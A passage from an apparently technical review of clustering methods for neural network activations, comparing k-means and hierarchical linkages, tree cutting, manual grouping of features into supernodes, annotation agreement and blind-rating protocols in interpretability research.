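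Their comparison with untrained networks is more informative. In those networks, the search gave every range vague labels such as "black or blue or grey", which it evidently returns when there is nothing to find. In a trained ResNet18, an image classifier, the weakest range had such labels in 93 per cent of the units examined, and the two strongest ranges had them in none. So the strong responses do carry information about objects, wherever the borders between ranges lie.

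La Rosa and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the ranges, by blanking out the activations in one range at a time. This changed between 9.7 and 13.8 per cent of the network's predictions, depending on the range, so the weaker responses do matter to the output. But blanking out any sizeable band of activations might change a similar share of predictions, so the test does not show that the network treats the five ranges as distinct.

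### Cluster Paths

More recent work uses k-means to follow an input through several layers. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) cluster the activations at each chosen layer separately and describe an input by the sequence of clusters it falls into. They used k-means++ with ten restarts. They chose k-means because its running time grows linearly with the number of items and because k is the only setting. Hierarchical clustering and other alternatives proved too computationally demanding for a large vision model.

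In one experiment, Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a network to tell cats from dogs in pictures where a coloured patch nearly always matched the animal, red for cats and blue for dogs. They grouped 10,000 pictures into two clusters at each of three layers and three clusters at the last. Of the 4,578 pictures on one path, 4,576 had a blue patch, and of the 4,572 on another, 4,567 had a red one. A third path held 847 pictures with patches of various colours, split about evenly between cats and dogs. When they randomised the patch colours in the test pictures, the network's accuracy fell from 96.5 to 54 per cent. This drop is good evidence that the main clusters reflect something the network relies on, because it came from changing the input and not from the clustering. The third path appeared only because they allowed three clusters at the last layer. With two, k-means would have had to put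 those pictures with the red or the blue ones.

To choose k, they tried several values and measured how well a separate classifier could predict the network's output from the path alone. They then took the smallest k beyond which the prediction hardly improved. For a network that sorts faces into five hair types, the classifier's predictions matched the network's output 81 per cent of the time with 5 clusters at the last layer, 88 per cent with 10 and about 90 per cent with 15. This rule suits a short summary that predicts the output, but it does not show how many categories there are, because dividing a continuum more finely also improves prediction up to a point.

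Kroeger and Bindschaedler also added noise to the pictures of faces. At a moderate level of noise, 90 per cent of the cluster assignments stayed the same and accuracy was 93 per cent. With the strongest combination of rotation, shifting and rescaling, 77 per cent stayed the same and accuracy was 90 per cent. The two researchers interpret such changes in the path as an early warning that the network's internal processing is becoming unstable. They may be right, but an item close to a border can also change cluster after a tiny shift, even if the network handles it the same way as before. Checking whether the items that changed cluster were originally near a border could separate the two explanations.

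The computing resources that hierarchical clustering needs are a convincing reason to avoid it for the large vision model, but a less convincing one for the cat and dog pictures. Ten thousand pictures have about 50 million pairwise distances, which an ordinary computer can handle, so comparing the two algorithms on those activations would have been feasible.

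## How hierarchical clustering builds and cuts a tree

K-means requires the number of groups at the start, but hierarchical clustering lets the researcher decide where to cut the tree after the algorithm has built it. Elman used hierarchical clustering on his 29 words, and Dalvi and colleagues used it on their tokens from BERT. The tree depends on the linkage, the rule for measuring the distance between two groups.

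### Merging and linkage

Müllner (2011), in *Modern hierarchical, agglomerative clustering algorithms*, sets out the procedure that the common versions share:

1. Put every item in a cluster of its own.
2. Merge the two clusters that are closest to each other.
3. Work out the distance from the new cluster to each of the others.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one cluster is left.

Joining N items into one cluster always takes N − 1 merges. The dendrogram shows each merge at a height equal to the distance between the two clusters it joined. Cutting the dendrogram at some height undoes every merge above the cut and leaves separate groups.

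Let G and H be two clusters, with x any member of G and y any member of H. Single linkage uses the closest pair of members:

d(G,H) = min ‖x − y‖

Complete linkage uses the pair that is furthest apart:

d(G,H) = max ‖x − y‖

Average linkage takes the mean over all pairs:

d(G,H) = (1 / (|G| |H|)) × Σₓ Σᵧ ‖x − y‖

Ward linkage measures how much the merge would raise φ, the sum of squared distances that k-means minimises. If g and h are the centroids of the two clusters, the rise is

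Δ(G,H) = (|G| |H| / (|G| + |H|)) × ‖g − h‖²

This follows from the identity used to explain step 3 of Lloyd's algorithm. The merge changes the centre for the members of G from g to m, which increases their sum of squared distances to the centre by |G| ‖g − m‖². The sum for the members of H likewise increases by |H| ‖h − m‖². Since m is the weighted average of g and h, the two increases add up to Δ.

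According to *Data Aggregation for Hierarchical Clustering* (2023), single, complete and average linkage work with any distance, while Ward linkage needs squared distances and is closely tied to Euclidean distance. Murtagh and Legendre (2011), in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*, found that two standard functions in the statistics language R, both labelled "ward", gave different results on the same input because one required squared distances as input and the other squared the distances itself. For activations of length 1, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, so it is correct input for the first function, but the second would wrongly square it again.

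### The six points as a tree

The six points from the k-means example were A = 0, B = 2, C = 4.1, D = 6.3, E = 9 and F = 9.2. The table lists the cluster each merge creates and the height of the merge. For Ward, the height is the rise in φ.

| Merge | Single | Complete | Average | Ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EF, 0.2 | EF, 0.2 | EF, 0.2 | EF, 0.02 |
| 2 | AB, 2 | AB, 2 | AB, 2 | AB, 2 |
| 3 | ABC, 2.1 | CD, 2.2 | CD, 2.2 | CD, 2.42 |
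| 4 | ABCD, 2.2 | CDEF, 5.1 | CDEF, 3.9 | CDEF, 15.21 |
| 5 | all, 2.7 | all, 9.2 | all, 6.15 | all, 50.43 |

Single and average linkage first differ at the third merge. C lies 2.1 from B and 2.2 from D. Single linkage uses only the distance to B, so C joins AB. Average linkage uses the mean of C's distances to A and B, which is 3.1, so C joins D instead.

Cutting each tree into two groups gives ABCD and EF for single linkage, and AB and CDEF for the other three. Only single linkage splits the points at the widest gap, the 2.7 between D and E. The other three produce the worse of the two k-means solutions.

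Ward and k-means both try to keep φ small, but Ward's two clusters have a φ of 19.65, while the best split, ABC and DEF, has a φ of 13.65. Ward misses the best split because at each step it makes the merge that raises φ least, and it can't undo a merge later. Its three clusters (AB, CD and EF) have the lowest φ possible for three clusters, 4.44. The best two clusters separate C from D, which Ward has already joined, so no tree can contain both the best three clusters and the best two. Murtagh and Legendre accordingly describe Ward merging as a heuristic, whose solution may be good without being the best.

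A small change to the data can change the whole tree. If B moves from 2 to 2.1, it is closer to C than to A, so it merges with C first. Complete, average and Ward linkage then all end with ABC and DEF, while single linkage still gives ABCD and EF. *Methods of Hierarchical Clustering* (Murtagh and Contreras, 2011) describes the procedure as greedy and its steps as irreversible, which is true of every linkage, even though the change doesn't affect single linkage here. K-means reassigns items as its centroids move, though it can also get stuck in a local optimum.

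The ARI between the best k-means split and the single-linkage split is 0.32, the same as between the two k-means solutions. The single-linkage and average-linkage splits have 3 pairs in common. Each puts 7 of the 15 pairs together, so chance alone would give 49/15, or 3.27, and

ARI = (3 − 3.27) / (7 − 3.27) ≈ −0.07

Two hierarchical clusterings of the same points, with the same distances, therefore agree slightly less than expected by chance. Although both group A with B, C with D, and E with F, they differ in whether C and D are then grouped with the pair on their left or the pair on their right.

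### How each linkage fails

The typical failure of single linkage is chaining. A and D are 6.3 apart but share a cluster because B and C form a path of short steps between them. In activations, a few tokens with intermediate meanings can connect two dense groups in the same way. Single linkage also tends to merge outliers last, so cutting the tree into ten groups may produce one very large cluster and nine single tokens.

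*Distributed Lance-William Clustering Algorithm* (2017) describes complete-linkage clusters as round and single-linkage clusters as long. Complete linkage prevents chains because every member of a new cluster has to lie within the merge height of every other. However, one outlier can determine a cluster's distance from a group and keep the two separate, even when the cluster's other members lie next to that group. Complete linkage can also split a long, continuous group because its ends are far apart.

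Average linkage is a compromise between single and complete linkage, but its merges depend on the sizes of the distances as well as their order. Single and complete linkage each use one distance per pair of clusters, so any change that preserves the order of all distances leaves their merges the same. For vectors of length 1, cosine and Euclidean distances have the same order, so single and complete linkage make the same merges with either, while average linkage may make different ones.

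Ward linkage, like k-means, tends to produce compact groups of similar size, because the factor |G| |H| / (|G| + |H|) makes the increase in φ smaller when one of the merged clusters is small. The earlier example had 10,000 common items spread evenly between 0 and 4, and 20 rare items at 12. Suppose Ward linkage has merged the common items into two halves, centred at 1 and 3. Joining the halves would raise φ by 10,000. Joining the rare items to the upper half would raise it by only about 1,610, although they lie far outside it, so Ward linkage makes that merge first. With average linkage, the halves are 2 apart and the rare items are 9 from the nearer half, so the rare items stay separate until the last merge, as they do with single and complete linkage. On such data the choice of linkage matters more than the choice between k-means and a tree.

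### Time and memory

If an algorithm searches all pairs of clusters again at every step, its running time grows with the cube of the number of items. Murtagh and Contreras explain a faster method that follows a chain from any cluster to its nearest neighbour, then to that cluster's nearest neighbour, until it reaches two clusters that are each other's nearest. It can then merge those two without checking the other pairs. *Hierarchical Agglomerative Graph Clustering in Nearly-Linear Time* (2021) notes that this method brings all four linkages down to quadratic time, so twice as many tokens take about four times as long.

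Müllner shows that no algorithm that starts from a table of distances can beat this in general, because a change to any single distance can alter the tree. Much faster exact methods that start from the vectors are also unlikely, according to *Chamfer-Linkage for Hierarchical Agglomerative Clustering* (2026), because even the first merge requires finding the closest pair. Methods that skip most pairs are faster, but they work only if most similarities are small enough to ignore.

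Memory often limits hierarchical clustering before running time does. Dalvi and colleagues say Ward clustering needs about 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 vectors. Their random sample of 250,000 news sentences contained about 5 million tokens. Because memory use grows with the square of the number of vectors, clustering all of them would have taken 625 times as much, or 250,000 gigabytes. So they cut the sample to about 210,000 tokens, partly by dropping words that occurred only once, which meant those words could not appear in any cluster.

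This limit comes from storing the distances, which Ward linkage does not strictly require. Murtagh and Contreras point out that a program can keep only each cluster's centroid and calculate distances when it needs them, so memory grows in proportion to the number of items. Müllner's *fastcluster* offers memory-saving routines of this kind for vectors. Clustering millions of tokens is still difficult because the time grows quadratically, but a few hundred concept vectors take almost no time under any linkage.

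### Why a tree is not evidence of a hierarchy

If the activations were hierarchical, their groups would contain smaller groups, as "animals" might contain "fish" and "birds". A dendrogram alone isn't evidence of this, because any table of distances yields one and every branch in it has a neighbour. The BERT tree is informative because the percentages were next to the sums of money rather than one of the many other groups.

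Long branches near the top of a tree can mislead too. Suppose N points lie evenly along a line of length L. Merging the two halves raises φ by NL²/16, and merging two neighbouring quarters raises it by NL²/128. The last merge in a Ward tree is therefore about eight times as high as the one before, so the tree appears to show two sharply separated groups even though the points are evenly spaced. Under average linkage, the last merge is about twice as high as the one before.

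The order of the labels along the bottom of a dendrogram carries little information. Müllner notes that a drawing can contain an order that is not in the data. Swapping the two sides of any merge leaves the tree unchanged, so the tree for Elman's 29 words has 2²⁸, or about 268 million, possible drawings. Two adjacent words may have joined only at the top of the tree.

A tree also forces distances into a particular pattern. Let h(i,j) be the height at which items i and j first fall into the same cluster. Under the four linkages here, any three items satisfy

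h(i,j) ≤ max( h(i,k), h(k,j) )

which mathematicians call the ultrametric inequality. It means that the two largest of the three heights are equal. Nested categories come close to this: two birds might lie near each other and about equally far from a fish. Points along a continuum do not. A is 4.1 from C and B is 2.1 from C, but the average-linkage tree puts both pairs at 6.15. How far the original distances depart from the pattern is thus a better clue to hierarchy than the existence of a tree.

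### The cophenetic correlation

The cophenetic correlation measures this departure. For every pair of items, one takes the original distance d and the height h at which the tree first joins them, then calculates the ordinary correlation between the two lists:

r = Σ (d − d̄)(h − h̄) / √( Σ (d − d̄)² × Σ (h − h̄)² )

Here d̄ and h̄ are the averages over all pairs. A value of 1 means the heights rise in exact proportion to the distances, and lower values mean the tree distorts them. On the six points, r is 0.62 for single linkage and 0.72 for both complete and average linkage.

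These numbers do not separate a hierarchy from a continuum. Eight evenly spaced points have no groups at all, yet average linkage can give them a tree with an r of 0.69, almost the same as the six points. (The exact tree depends on how the program breaks ties, since all neighbours are equally close. The 0.69 comes from merging them in pairs.)

A high value can also come from a single split. For four points at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and four more at 100, 101, 102 and 103, average linkage gives an r above 0.999, because nearly all the variation in the distances comes from the gap between the two sets. The points within each set are evenly spaced, so the lower branches mean nothing, but these branches hardly affect r. A researcher who wants to interpret small branches should calculate r within the larger ones.

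Using r to choose a linkage favours average linkage. For a fixed sequence of merges, r is highest when the height of each merge is the average distance between its two sides, and average linkage uses those heights. It can still have a lower r than another linkage if it merges the wrong clusters. A higher r shows that the tree follows the distances more closely, but cutting that tree may still give the wrong groups. On the six points, single linkage had the lowest r but was the only one to cut at the widest gap.

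### Where to cut

The simplest rule is to cut the tree at a fixed number of groups. Dalvi and colleagues chose 1,000 groups per layer, averaging about 210 tokens each, because they wanted few clusters with more than 1,000 tokens and few with under five different words. This keeps the clusters readable, but it sets the level of detail by cluster size rather than by gaps in the activations. Because every layer is cut into the same number of groups, the count can't be used to tell whether a later layer has more groups than an earlier one.

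Choosing a fixed number of groups means cutting the whole tree at one height. If tokens for numbers are spread widely and tokens for football clubs lie close together, a cut high enough to keep the numbers in one group may merge the football clubs with other sports teams. A lower cut separates the clubs from the other teams but also splits up the numbers.

Dynamic tree cutting avoids this by allowing different heights in different branches, depending on their shape. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) applied it to sets of neurons instead of activation vectors. For each of 150 concepts, such as a type of phrase or a topic, they had found 256 neurons in the language model Gemma-2-9B. Shifting the values of these neurons makes the model write about the concept. They measured the overlap between two sets with the Jaccard index, which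 is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. The distance was 1 minus this index. Average linkage suits such data because it works with any distance measure.

The cut grouped 135 of the concepts into 26 clusters and left 15 unassigned, which a plain horizontal cut can do only by making them clusters of one. The number of clusters depends partly on choices by Ernst and colleagues, who set the minimum cluster size to three and picked a splitting level that favours many small clusters, because they had few items. Neurons common to most sets also raise the overlaps. They found 81 neurons that each appear in more than 80 per cent of the sets, and two sets that shared exactly 81 neurons would have a Jaccard index of 0.19 without sharing any topic-specific neurons.

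Ernst and colleagues judge most of the clusters coherent, though some mix quite different concepts. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, one cluster combines nine concepts from law and finance with one about temperature measurements. They chose neurons that affect the output, but this doesn't show that the model uses the boundaries between the clusters.

A third approach makes the stopping point follow from a cost. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of a small language model into thousands of simple pieces and estimated which pieces matter at each token. They then grouped pieces that tend to matter together, so their clusters are also parts of the network and not groups of activations. They based the cost on minimum description length, the principle that the best description of data is the shortest:

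cost = Σᵢ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

Here k is the number of groups, sᵢ is how often group i matters, and rᵢ is the number of pieces in it. The first term accounts for naming a group each time it matters, and the second for describing its contents. Merging two pieces saves a name if they usually matter together, but if they rarely do, it means describing a piece that isn't needed.

For two single pieces that matter equally often, Bushnaq and colleagues derive a rule. Let p be the share of the first piece's occurrences in which the second also matters. If k is large, merging them lowers the cost when

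α < (p / (1 − p)) × (log₂ k) / 2

With 1,024 groups, pieces that coincide 80 per cent of the time should merge if α is below 20, and pieces that coincide 50 per cent of the time should merge only if α is below 5. The researcher therefore chooses α instead of the number of groups. This is an improvement because α sets how much weight to give the length of each group's description, but a different α still gives a different number of groups.

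Bushnaq and colleagues also tried to reduce the damage from early merges. Their algorithm ranks the possible merges from best to worst and picks one at random, strongly favouring those near the top. At their setting, it picks the top-ranked merge about 18 per cent of the time and one of the top five about 63 per cent of the time. This could help with the six points. If B first merges with C instead of A, and Ward linkage makes the remaining choices as usual, the result is the best split. However, as with k-means, two runs can give different results.

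The algorithm merges groups until only one remains, then goes back to the point where further merging stopped lowering the objective function. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the resulting clusters, because they could usually interpret the individual pieces without them.

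## Grouping by hand: choosing, naming and merging clusters

Many researchers not only set the number of clusters but also decide which items belong together. Some choose the categories before extracting any vectors, while others merge, name or discard clusters after an algorithm has produced them. People know things about words and pictures that distances between activations don't capture, but they can also see a shared theme in groups that have none.

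### Fixing the categories in advance

According to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), many studies take their concepts from existing sources, such as Wikipedia's classes or labelled data sets, while others have annotators identify them. If a researcher lists emotions, or sorts them into named families, and averages the activations for each entry, the list limits what the concept vectors can show. Later clustering cannot find a category missing from the list, or split an entry, because averaging has removed the differences within it.

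The researcher adds a judgement about which differences matter. Labels can separate the emotion in a comment from its topic, length and style. Fixed categories therefore suit questions about whether a category can be recovered from the activations, since a probe needs labels anyway, but they are a poor way to find out which categories a network has. Dalvi and colleagues point out that standard part-of-speech tags put all numbers in one class, so a study based on those tags would have missed BERT's separate clusters for percentages and sums of money.

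### Collecting neighbours and drawing on maps

A researcher can also start from one item and group it with its nearest neighbours. This works even for a category too rare to get its own cluster from k-means. But every item has nearest neighbours, including one in the middle of a continuum, and the group depends on the starting point. Among the six points on the line, grouping C with its two nearest neighbours gives BCD, while doing the same for D gives CDE. A researcher who tries several items and reports the one whose neighbours are easiest to interpret will make a continuum look like a set of categories.

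Others draw borders by eye on a two-dimensional map. A person can follow a ring or a curved band that k-means would cut into pieces. However, UMAP may have created some of the gaps on the map. Researchers also often colour the points by a known label, and someone who sees the colours is likely to draw the border where the colour changes, even if the points have no gap there. Drawing the borders before adding the colours avoids this second problem.

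### Supernodes in attribution graphs

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) relied on manual grouping to explain how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at its answers. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million features, units that are rarely active and often correspond to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, an attribution graph shows which features were active and how they influenced one another and the output. Removing the weak influences still left the graphs hard to follow, so the researchers merged features with related meanings and similar roles into "supernodes".

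For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin", the supernodes include "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say a capital". People can adapt such groups to the prompt. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, note that features for the surrounding southern states might share one group here, while Texas needs its own. A distance calculated from the features alone would be the same for every prompt, so it couldn't adapt the groups in this way.

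Lindsey and colleagues call their diagrams "subjectively determined" simplifications. They gained satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. According to *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, researchers usually inspect the features, group them by intuition and refine the groups by trial and error, which takes an experienced person about two hours per prompt. Readers see only the final grouping, so they can't tell how many other groupings would have given an equally convincing explanation.

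To guard against this, Lindsey and colleagues fixed their groups and labels before measuring the effects of interventions. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated features for California, the model output "Sacramento". The groups therefore affect the output much as their names suggest. It is less certain exactly which features belong in each group, because leaving a few out of "Texas" might have produced the same result.

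A later experiment supports this doubt. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) grouped features by written rules instead of intuition. They measured each feature's activation on a few extra prompts about the same concepts and used fixed thresholds to assign it one of four roles. For example, a feature that always peaks on "Texas" counts as a detector of that word, while one that peaks on words like "is" just before "Austin" counts as promoting "Austin". Features with the same role and name form a supernode. In Gemma-2-2B, the rules grouped 458 features for the Dallas prompt into eight supernodes, whereas a published hand-made version had 21 features in five.

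Birardi and Paulo then took prompts about 49 other states and tried to change the answer to "Austin" by suppressing features for the original state and amplifying those from the Dallas prompt. This worked for 40 states when the amplified features came from the rule-based groups and for 38 when they came from the hand-made groups. The suppressed features came from the rules in both cases. Two groupings of very different sizes did almost equally well, so the test can't show which has the right boundaries. Random features never produced the change, so the choice of features does matter.

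Automated grouping still involves human decisions. Birardi and Paulo based their four roles on earlier case studies and their own pilot work. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, grouped neurons with spectral clustering, which redescribes items by their similarities to one another before running k-means. They found no agreed standard for a good group of neurons, or supernode, so they wrote their own: members should play similar roles, no group should dominate, and neurons with opposite effects on the output should stay apart. They also chose the number of groups by hand. Their criteria may be wrong, but other researchers can apply or dispute them because they are written down.

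### The annotation of BERT's clusters

After an algorithm forms the clusters, people still decide which ones are meaningful. Dalvi and colleagues showed their three annotators each cluster as a word cloud, with frequent words larger, along with the sentences the words came from. The annotators answered "yes", "no" or "don't know" to two questions. The first was whether the cluster was meaningful, and if they said yes, they named it. The second was whether the cluster and its sibling, the one next to it in the tree, would form a meaningful group together.

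The annotators judged 87 per cent of the clusters and 142 of 187 sibling pairs (76 per cent) meaningful. Dalvi and colleagues drew the sample at random from the last layer's clusters and counted the rejected ones, so they did not get the 87 per cent by showing only readable clusters.

They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance in the same way as the ARI:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

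Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa was 0.61 for the first question and 0.64 for the second. Kappa for the first question is much lower than the observed agreement of 92 per cent because two people who each said yes to 87 per cent of the clusters at random would agree on 0.87² + 0.13², or about 77 per cent, of them.

Even these kappas probably overstate the agreement, because they compare each annotator with the consolidated answer rather than with the other annotators, and each annotator's own judgements contributed to that answer. The scores also leave out the cluster names, so two annotators could agree that a cluster was meaningful for different reasons.

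Dalvi and colleagues report no acceptance rate for random groups, which makes the 87 per cent hard to interpret. They counted a shared meaning, word ending or capital letter as enough to make a concept, so annotators might accept many arbitrary groups of capitalised words as "names". The second question has a similar problem. *ConceptX* (2022), which describes such an annotation platform, gives the example of combining a cluster of Hindu names with one of Muslim names. But any two clusters of personal names would combine into a larger one, wherever they lay in the tree. To show that sibling clusters are more closely related than other pairs, researchers would have to ask about distant pairs too.

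The instructions also affected the names. Dalvi and colleagues told annotators to consider meaning first, then syntax, then anything else. Of the 174 resulting labels, 152 concern meaning and one concerns syntax. This is weak evidence that BERT's last layer groups words mainly by meaning. In an automatic comparison of all 1,000 clusters, 23 per cent matched a pattern of capital letters and 10 per cent matched a standard set of semantic tags, though those tags were less detailed than the annotators' labels. Annotators also saw labels from earlier rounds, which saved time but encouraged them to reuse names.

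A cluster's name can add an interpretation that goes beyond the words in it. One cluster contained "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" along with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". Dalvi and colleagues called it feminine roles and concluded that BERT had learned to associate these jobs with women. But "people who look after a home or children" would fit the same words. Researchers could decide between the two names by checking which clusters contain "Dad" and "actress".

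### Names from language models

Language models are cheap enough to name every cluster, not just a sample, and people often like the names. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025), human raters accepted 95.8 per cent of the names that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave to clusters from models of program code. They considered 83.2 per cent of its labels for meaning better than the human ones, but only 38.4 per cent of its labels for syntax. However, these ratings only measure the quality of the names. A language model can also give an acceptable name to a group that an algorithm cut out of a continuum, so an acceptable name doesn't show that the cluster is real.

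The wording of the request can make this worse. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) asked a language model whether it found any common relation between a word and a list of others, then asked it to summarise "the most prominent relation". The second request only makes sense if the answer to the first is yes. Patel and colleagues instead let the model leave items ungrouped.

They used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to describe each feature in an attribution graph and sort the descriptions into supernodes. To compare the results with hand-made groups on 15 graphs, they had a language model summarise each group, then used the summary to pick out the one feature in ten that belonged to the group. The success rate was 67 per cent for hand-made groups, 81 per cent for automatic groups of roughly similar size and 22 per cent for random groups, compared with 10 per cent expected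 by chance.

The random groups probably beat chance because a summary of unrelated features still mentions some of them. An interpretability score therefore needs to be compared with the scores of random groups as well as with theoretical chance. Birardi and Paulo cite a more worrying result by Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that automatic interpretability scores can be similar for trained networks and networks with random weights.

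The 81 per cent also overstates the quality of the automatic groups, because GPT-5 mini formed them from the same kind of descriptions that the test used. In a second test, the language model had to pick out texts that activate the group's features. Hand-made and automatic groups both scored 82 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for random groups and 50 per cent for chance. On arithmetic prompts, Patel and colleagues found the automatic labels too coarse to capture the structure identified in earlier work.

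Arora and colleagues compared a human expert's descriptions of eight hand-made supernodes with a language model's. They tested how well another language model could use each description to predict what activates the supernode and how the supernode affects the output. For activation, the predictions' correlation with the true values averaged 0.78 using the expert's descriptions and 0.77 using the language model's. For effects on the output, the averages were 0.65 and 0.81. The language model had an advantage because, for each supernode, they kept the best of 20 descriptions it wrote, chosen by this same score.

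Automation also makes it easier to show only the readable results. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia prompts, had a language model rate how interesting they were, reviewed ten by hand and presented two. This is a sensible way to find hypotheses, which was their aim, but readers can't infer from two graphs what the other 998 look like.

Cluster names should not influence the clustering, no matter who supplies them. In *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026), a language model names each cluster from its most frequent tokens, a few contexts and the likely next tokens. The names are "hypotheses for inspection" and don't affect the clustering or its scores. Because the evidence comes mostly from frequent tokens, a name may fit the core of a cluster better than its border.

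### A blind-rating protocol

Researchers can make manual grouping testable with a procedure like this:

1. Before looking at the clusters, write down what counts as meaningful, how many exceptions a cluster may contain and whether a shared capital letter is enough.
2. Take all the clusters, or a random sample, and mix in control groups of the same sizes.
3. Have at least three people judge every group, without knowing which groups are controls or what the others answered.
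4. Calculate kappa between these people before they discuss their disagreements.
5. Report the acceptance rates for clusters and controls, and list every group, including the rejected ones.

The controls need the most thought. Raters easily reject groups of random newspaper words, so almost any clustering looks good by comparison. A harder control matches each cluster in part of speech, capital letters and word frequency. If raters accept 87 per cent of the clusters and 20 per cent of these controls, the items in each cluster have something in common beyond those properties. If they accept 80 per cent of the controls, the 87 per cent is only weak evidence of this. Researchers can test the borders between neighbouring clusters by swapping a few items and seeing whether raters notice.

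Cluster names need to be tested separately from the clusters themselves. Researchers can give people only the name and ask them to sort a mixture of members and non-members, or ask them to choose the right name for a cluster, as annotators did for groups of research papers in *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025). Two annotators chose the same label for 38 of 50 botany clusters, though they could agree on a wrong label.

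Wrong names can serve as controls too. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), people rated names for 100 concepts without knowing where the names came from. Names written by a language model received one of the top two ratings 79 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for names written by people. Both scored far above plausible but wrong names. The concepts were categories of text, but the same design would work for clusters of activations.

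If several people group the same items from scratch, the adjusted Rand index (ARI) can measure how well their partitions agree with one another or with those from Ward linkage and k-means.

### The charge of circularity

A sceptic may say that blind rating only confirms that people share habits of thought, because people recognise categories they already have and so will seem to find human categories in any network they study. Dalvi and colleagues partly accept this, writing that BERT may learn relations humans cannot comprehend. Their annotators would have rejected a cluster based on such a relation.

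The usual defence of grouping by hand is that a category has to be stated in human terms before anyone can test it. For example, the claim that a cluster contains decimal numbers used as percentages would be false if new percentages fell outside the cluster or other numbers fell inside it. The reasoning is circular only if the same judgement both forms the group and confirms it. Lindsey and colleagues avoided this by fixing their groups before intervening, since the names they chose could not affect the model's answer.

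This defence is right about named categories but too strong for clusters in general. Researchers can assign new items to a cluster by their distance from its centroid, and alter the activations to see whether the output changes, without knowing what the items have in common. They can therefore test whether an unnamed cluster is separate from the others and whether the network uses it. If they discard it because they can't interpret it, they may lose a distinction that the network relies on but people have no word for. They need a description only to claim that the cluster represents a particular category, such as percentages or southern states.

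## What changes when the algorithm is swapped on the same activations

Several studies have run more than one clustering algorithm on the same vectors, and k-means and Ward linkage often score similarly. But two algorithms can get the same score while grouping the items differently.

### Ward and k-means beside human groups

Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations*, compared the groups that experts form with those an algorithm finds in text embeddings. A text embedding is a single vector that a network outputs for a whole text. The texts were short Danish statements about responsible AI and the future of welfare, and English descriptions of how US federal agencies use AI. In each round, two experts separately arranged the same 20 statements on a flat canvas, placing similar statements close together.

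Rystrøm and colleagues grouped the statements in each expert's layout with Ward linkage, using a distance threshold set on hand-labelled examples, and dropped statements that ended up alone. They then ran Ward linkage on embeddings of the same statements from 32 models, setting the number of groups to the average across the two experts' layouts. On the Danish statements, the experts' groups had an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 0.33 with each other, and the best model's groups had an ARI of 0.27 with the experts'. On the English descriptions, the experts' ARI with each other was only 0.16, and several models scored slightly higher.

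When Rystrøm and colleagues replaced Ward linkage with k-means, the ranking of the models hardly changed. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.962, where 1 means the order is identical. The gap between humans and models was 0.194 with Ward and 0.202 with k-means. They conclude that the gap is not an artefact of the clustering procedure, and the results support this for these two algorithms.

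The check is less demanding than it looks. The models' scores on the Danish statements ranged from 0.02 to 0.27, so any two reasonable algorithms would rank most of the models in a similar order. The gap of 0.194 also seems to be an average over all the models, because the best one trailed the experts by only 0.06. The "human" groups also depended on an algorithm, since Ward linkage set the boundaries between groups after a person had placed each statement. Rystrøm and colleagues do not mention forming the experts' groups with k-means as well, so the reference may favour Ward slightly.

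Changing the number of groups made more difference than changing the algorithm. Using the silhouette score to choose the number separately for each model and round lowered the correlation with the original ranking to 0.91.

### Equal scores from different groups

Two algorithms can match the true categories equally well and still agree with each other no better than chance. Suppose 20 statements belong to two categories of ten. Ward linkage finds two groups but puts two statements from each category in the wrong group, and k-means does the same with four other statements. Both clusterings then have a purity of 0.8 and an ARI of 0.32 with the true categories. Yet each Ward group shares six statements with one k-means group and four with the other. Both clusterings therefore put the same 42 pairs together, compared with 42.6 expected by chance, so the ARI between the algorithms is −0.01.

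High scores would rule this out, because two clusterings that nearly match the categories must also be similar to each other. If each algorithm had swapped only one statement from each category, both would have an ARI of 0.62 with the categories, and the ARI between them could not fall below 0.32. Clusterings that are mostly wrong can differ more because they can make different errors.

Clustering scores on real activations are often low. In 2023, Nguyen and Kornblith compared five clustering methods before choosing Ward linkage for their main experiments. They trained VGG-16, an image classifier, on three image datasets and took the activations from the layer before the output. Each broad class contained four subclasses, and they tried to recover these by clustering the activations within each class. The table gives the purity of the resulting clusters.

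| Method | Entity-13 | Living-17 | Nonliving-26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.368 | 0.360 | 0.371 |
| Ward linkage | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.377 |
| Complete linkage | 0.337 | 0.340 | 0.344 |
| Average linkage | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.303 |
| Single linkage | 0.268 | 0.269 | 0.266 |

K-means and Ward linkage tie on the first collection and nearly tie on the other two. The choice of linkage matters much more than the choice between k-means and hierarchical clustering, as expected, since single linkage chains points together.

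But a purity of 0.368 is low. With four subclasses of equal size, purity can't fall below 0.25, and random groups score higher than that. The pictures come from ImageNet, which has 50 validation images per class. If Nguyen and Kornblith used those images and asked for four groups in each broad class, four random groups of equal size would have an average purity of about 0.31. K-means and Ward therefore tie at a score only slightly above chance, and they could still group many individual pictures differently.

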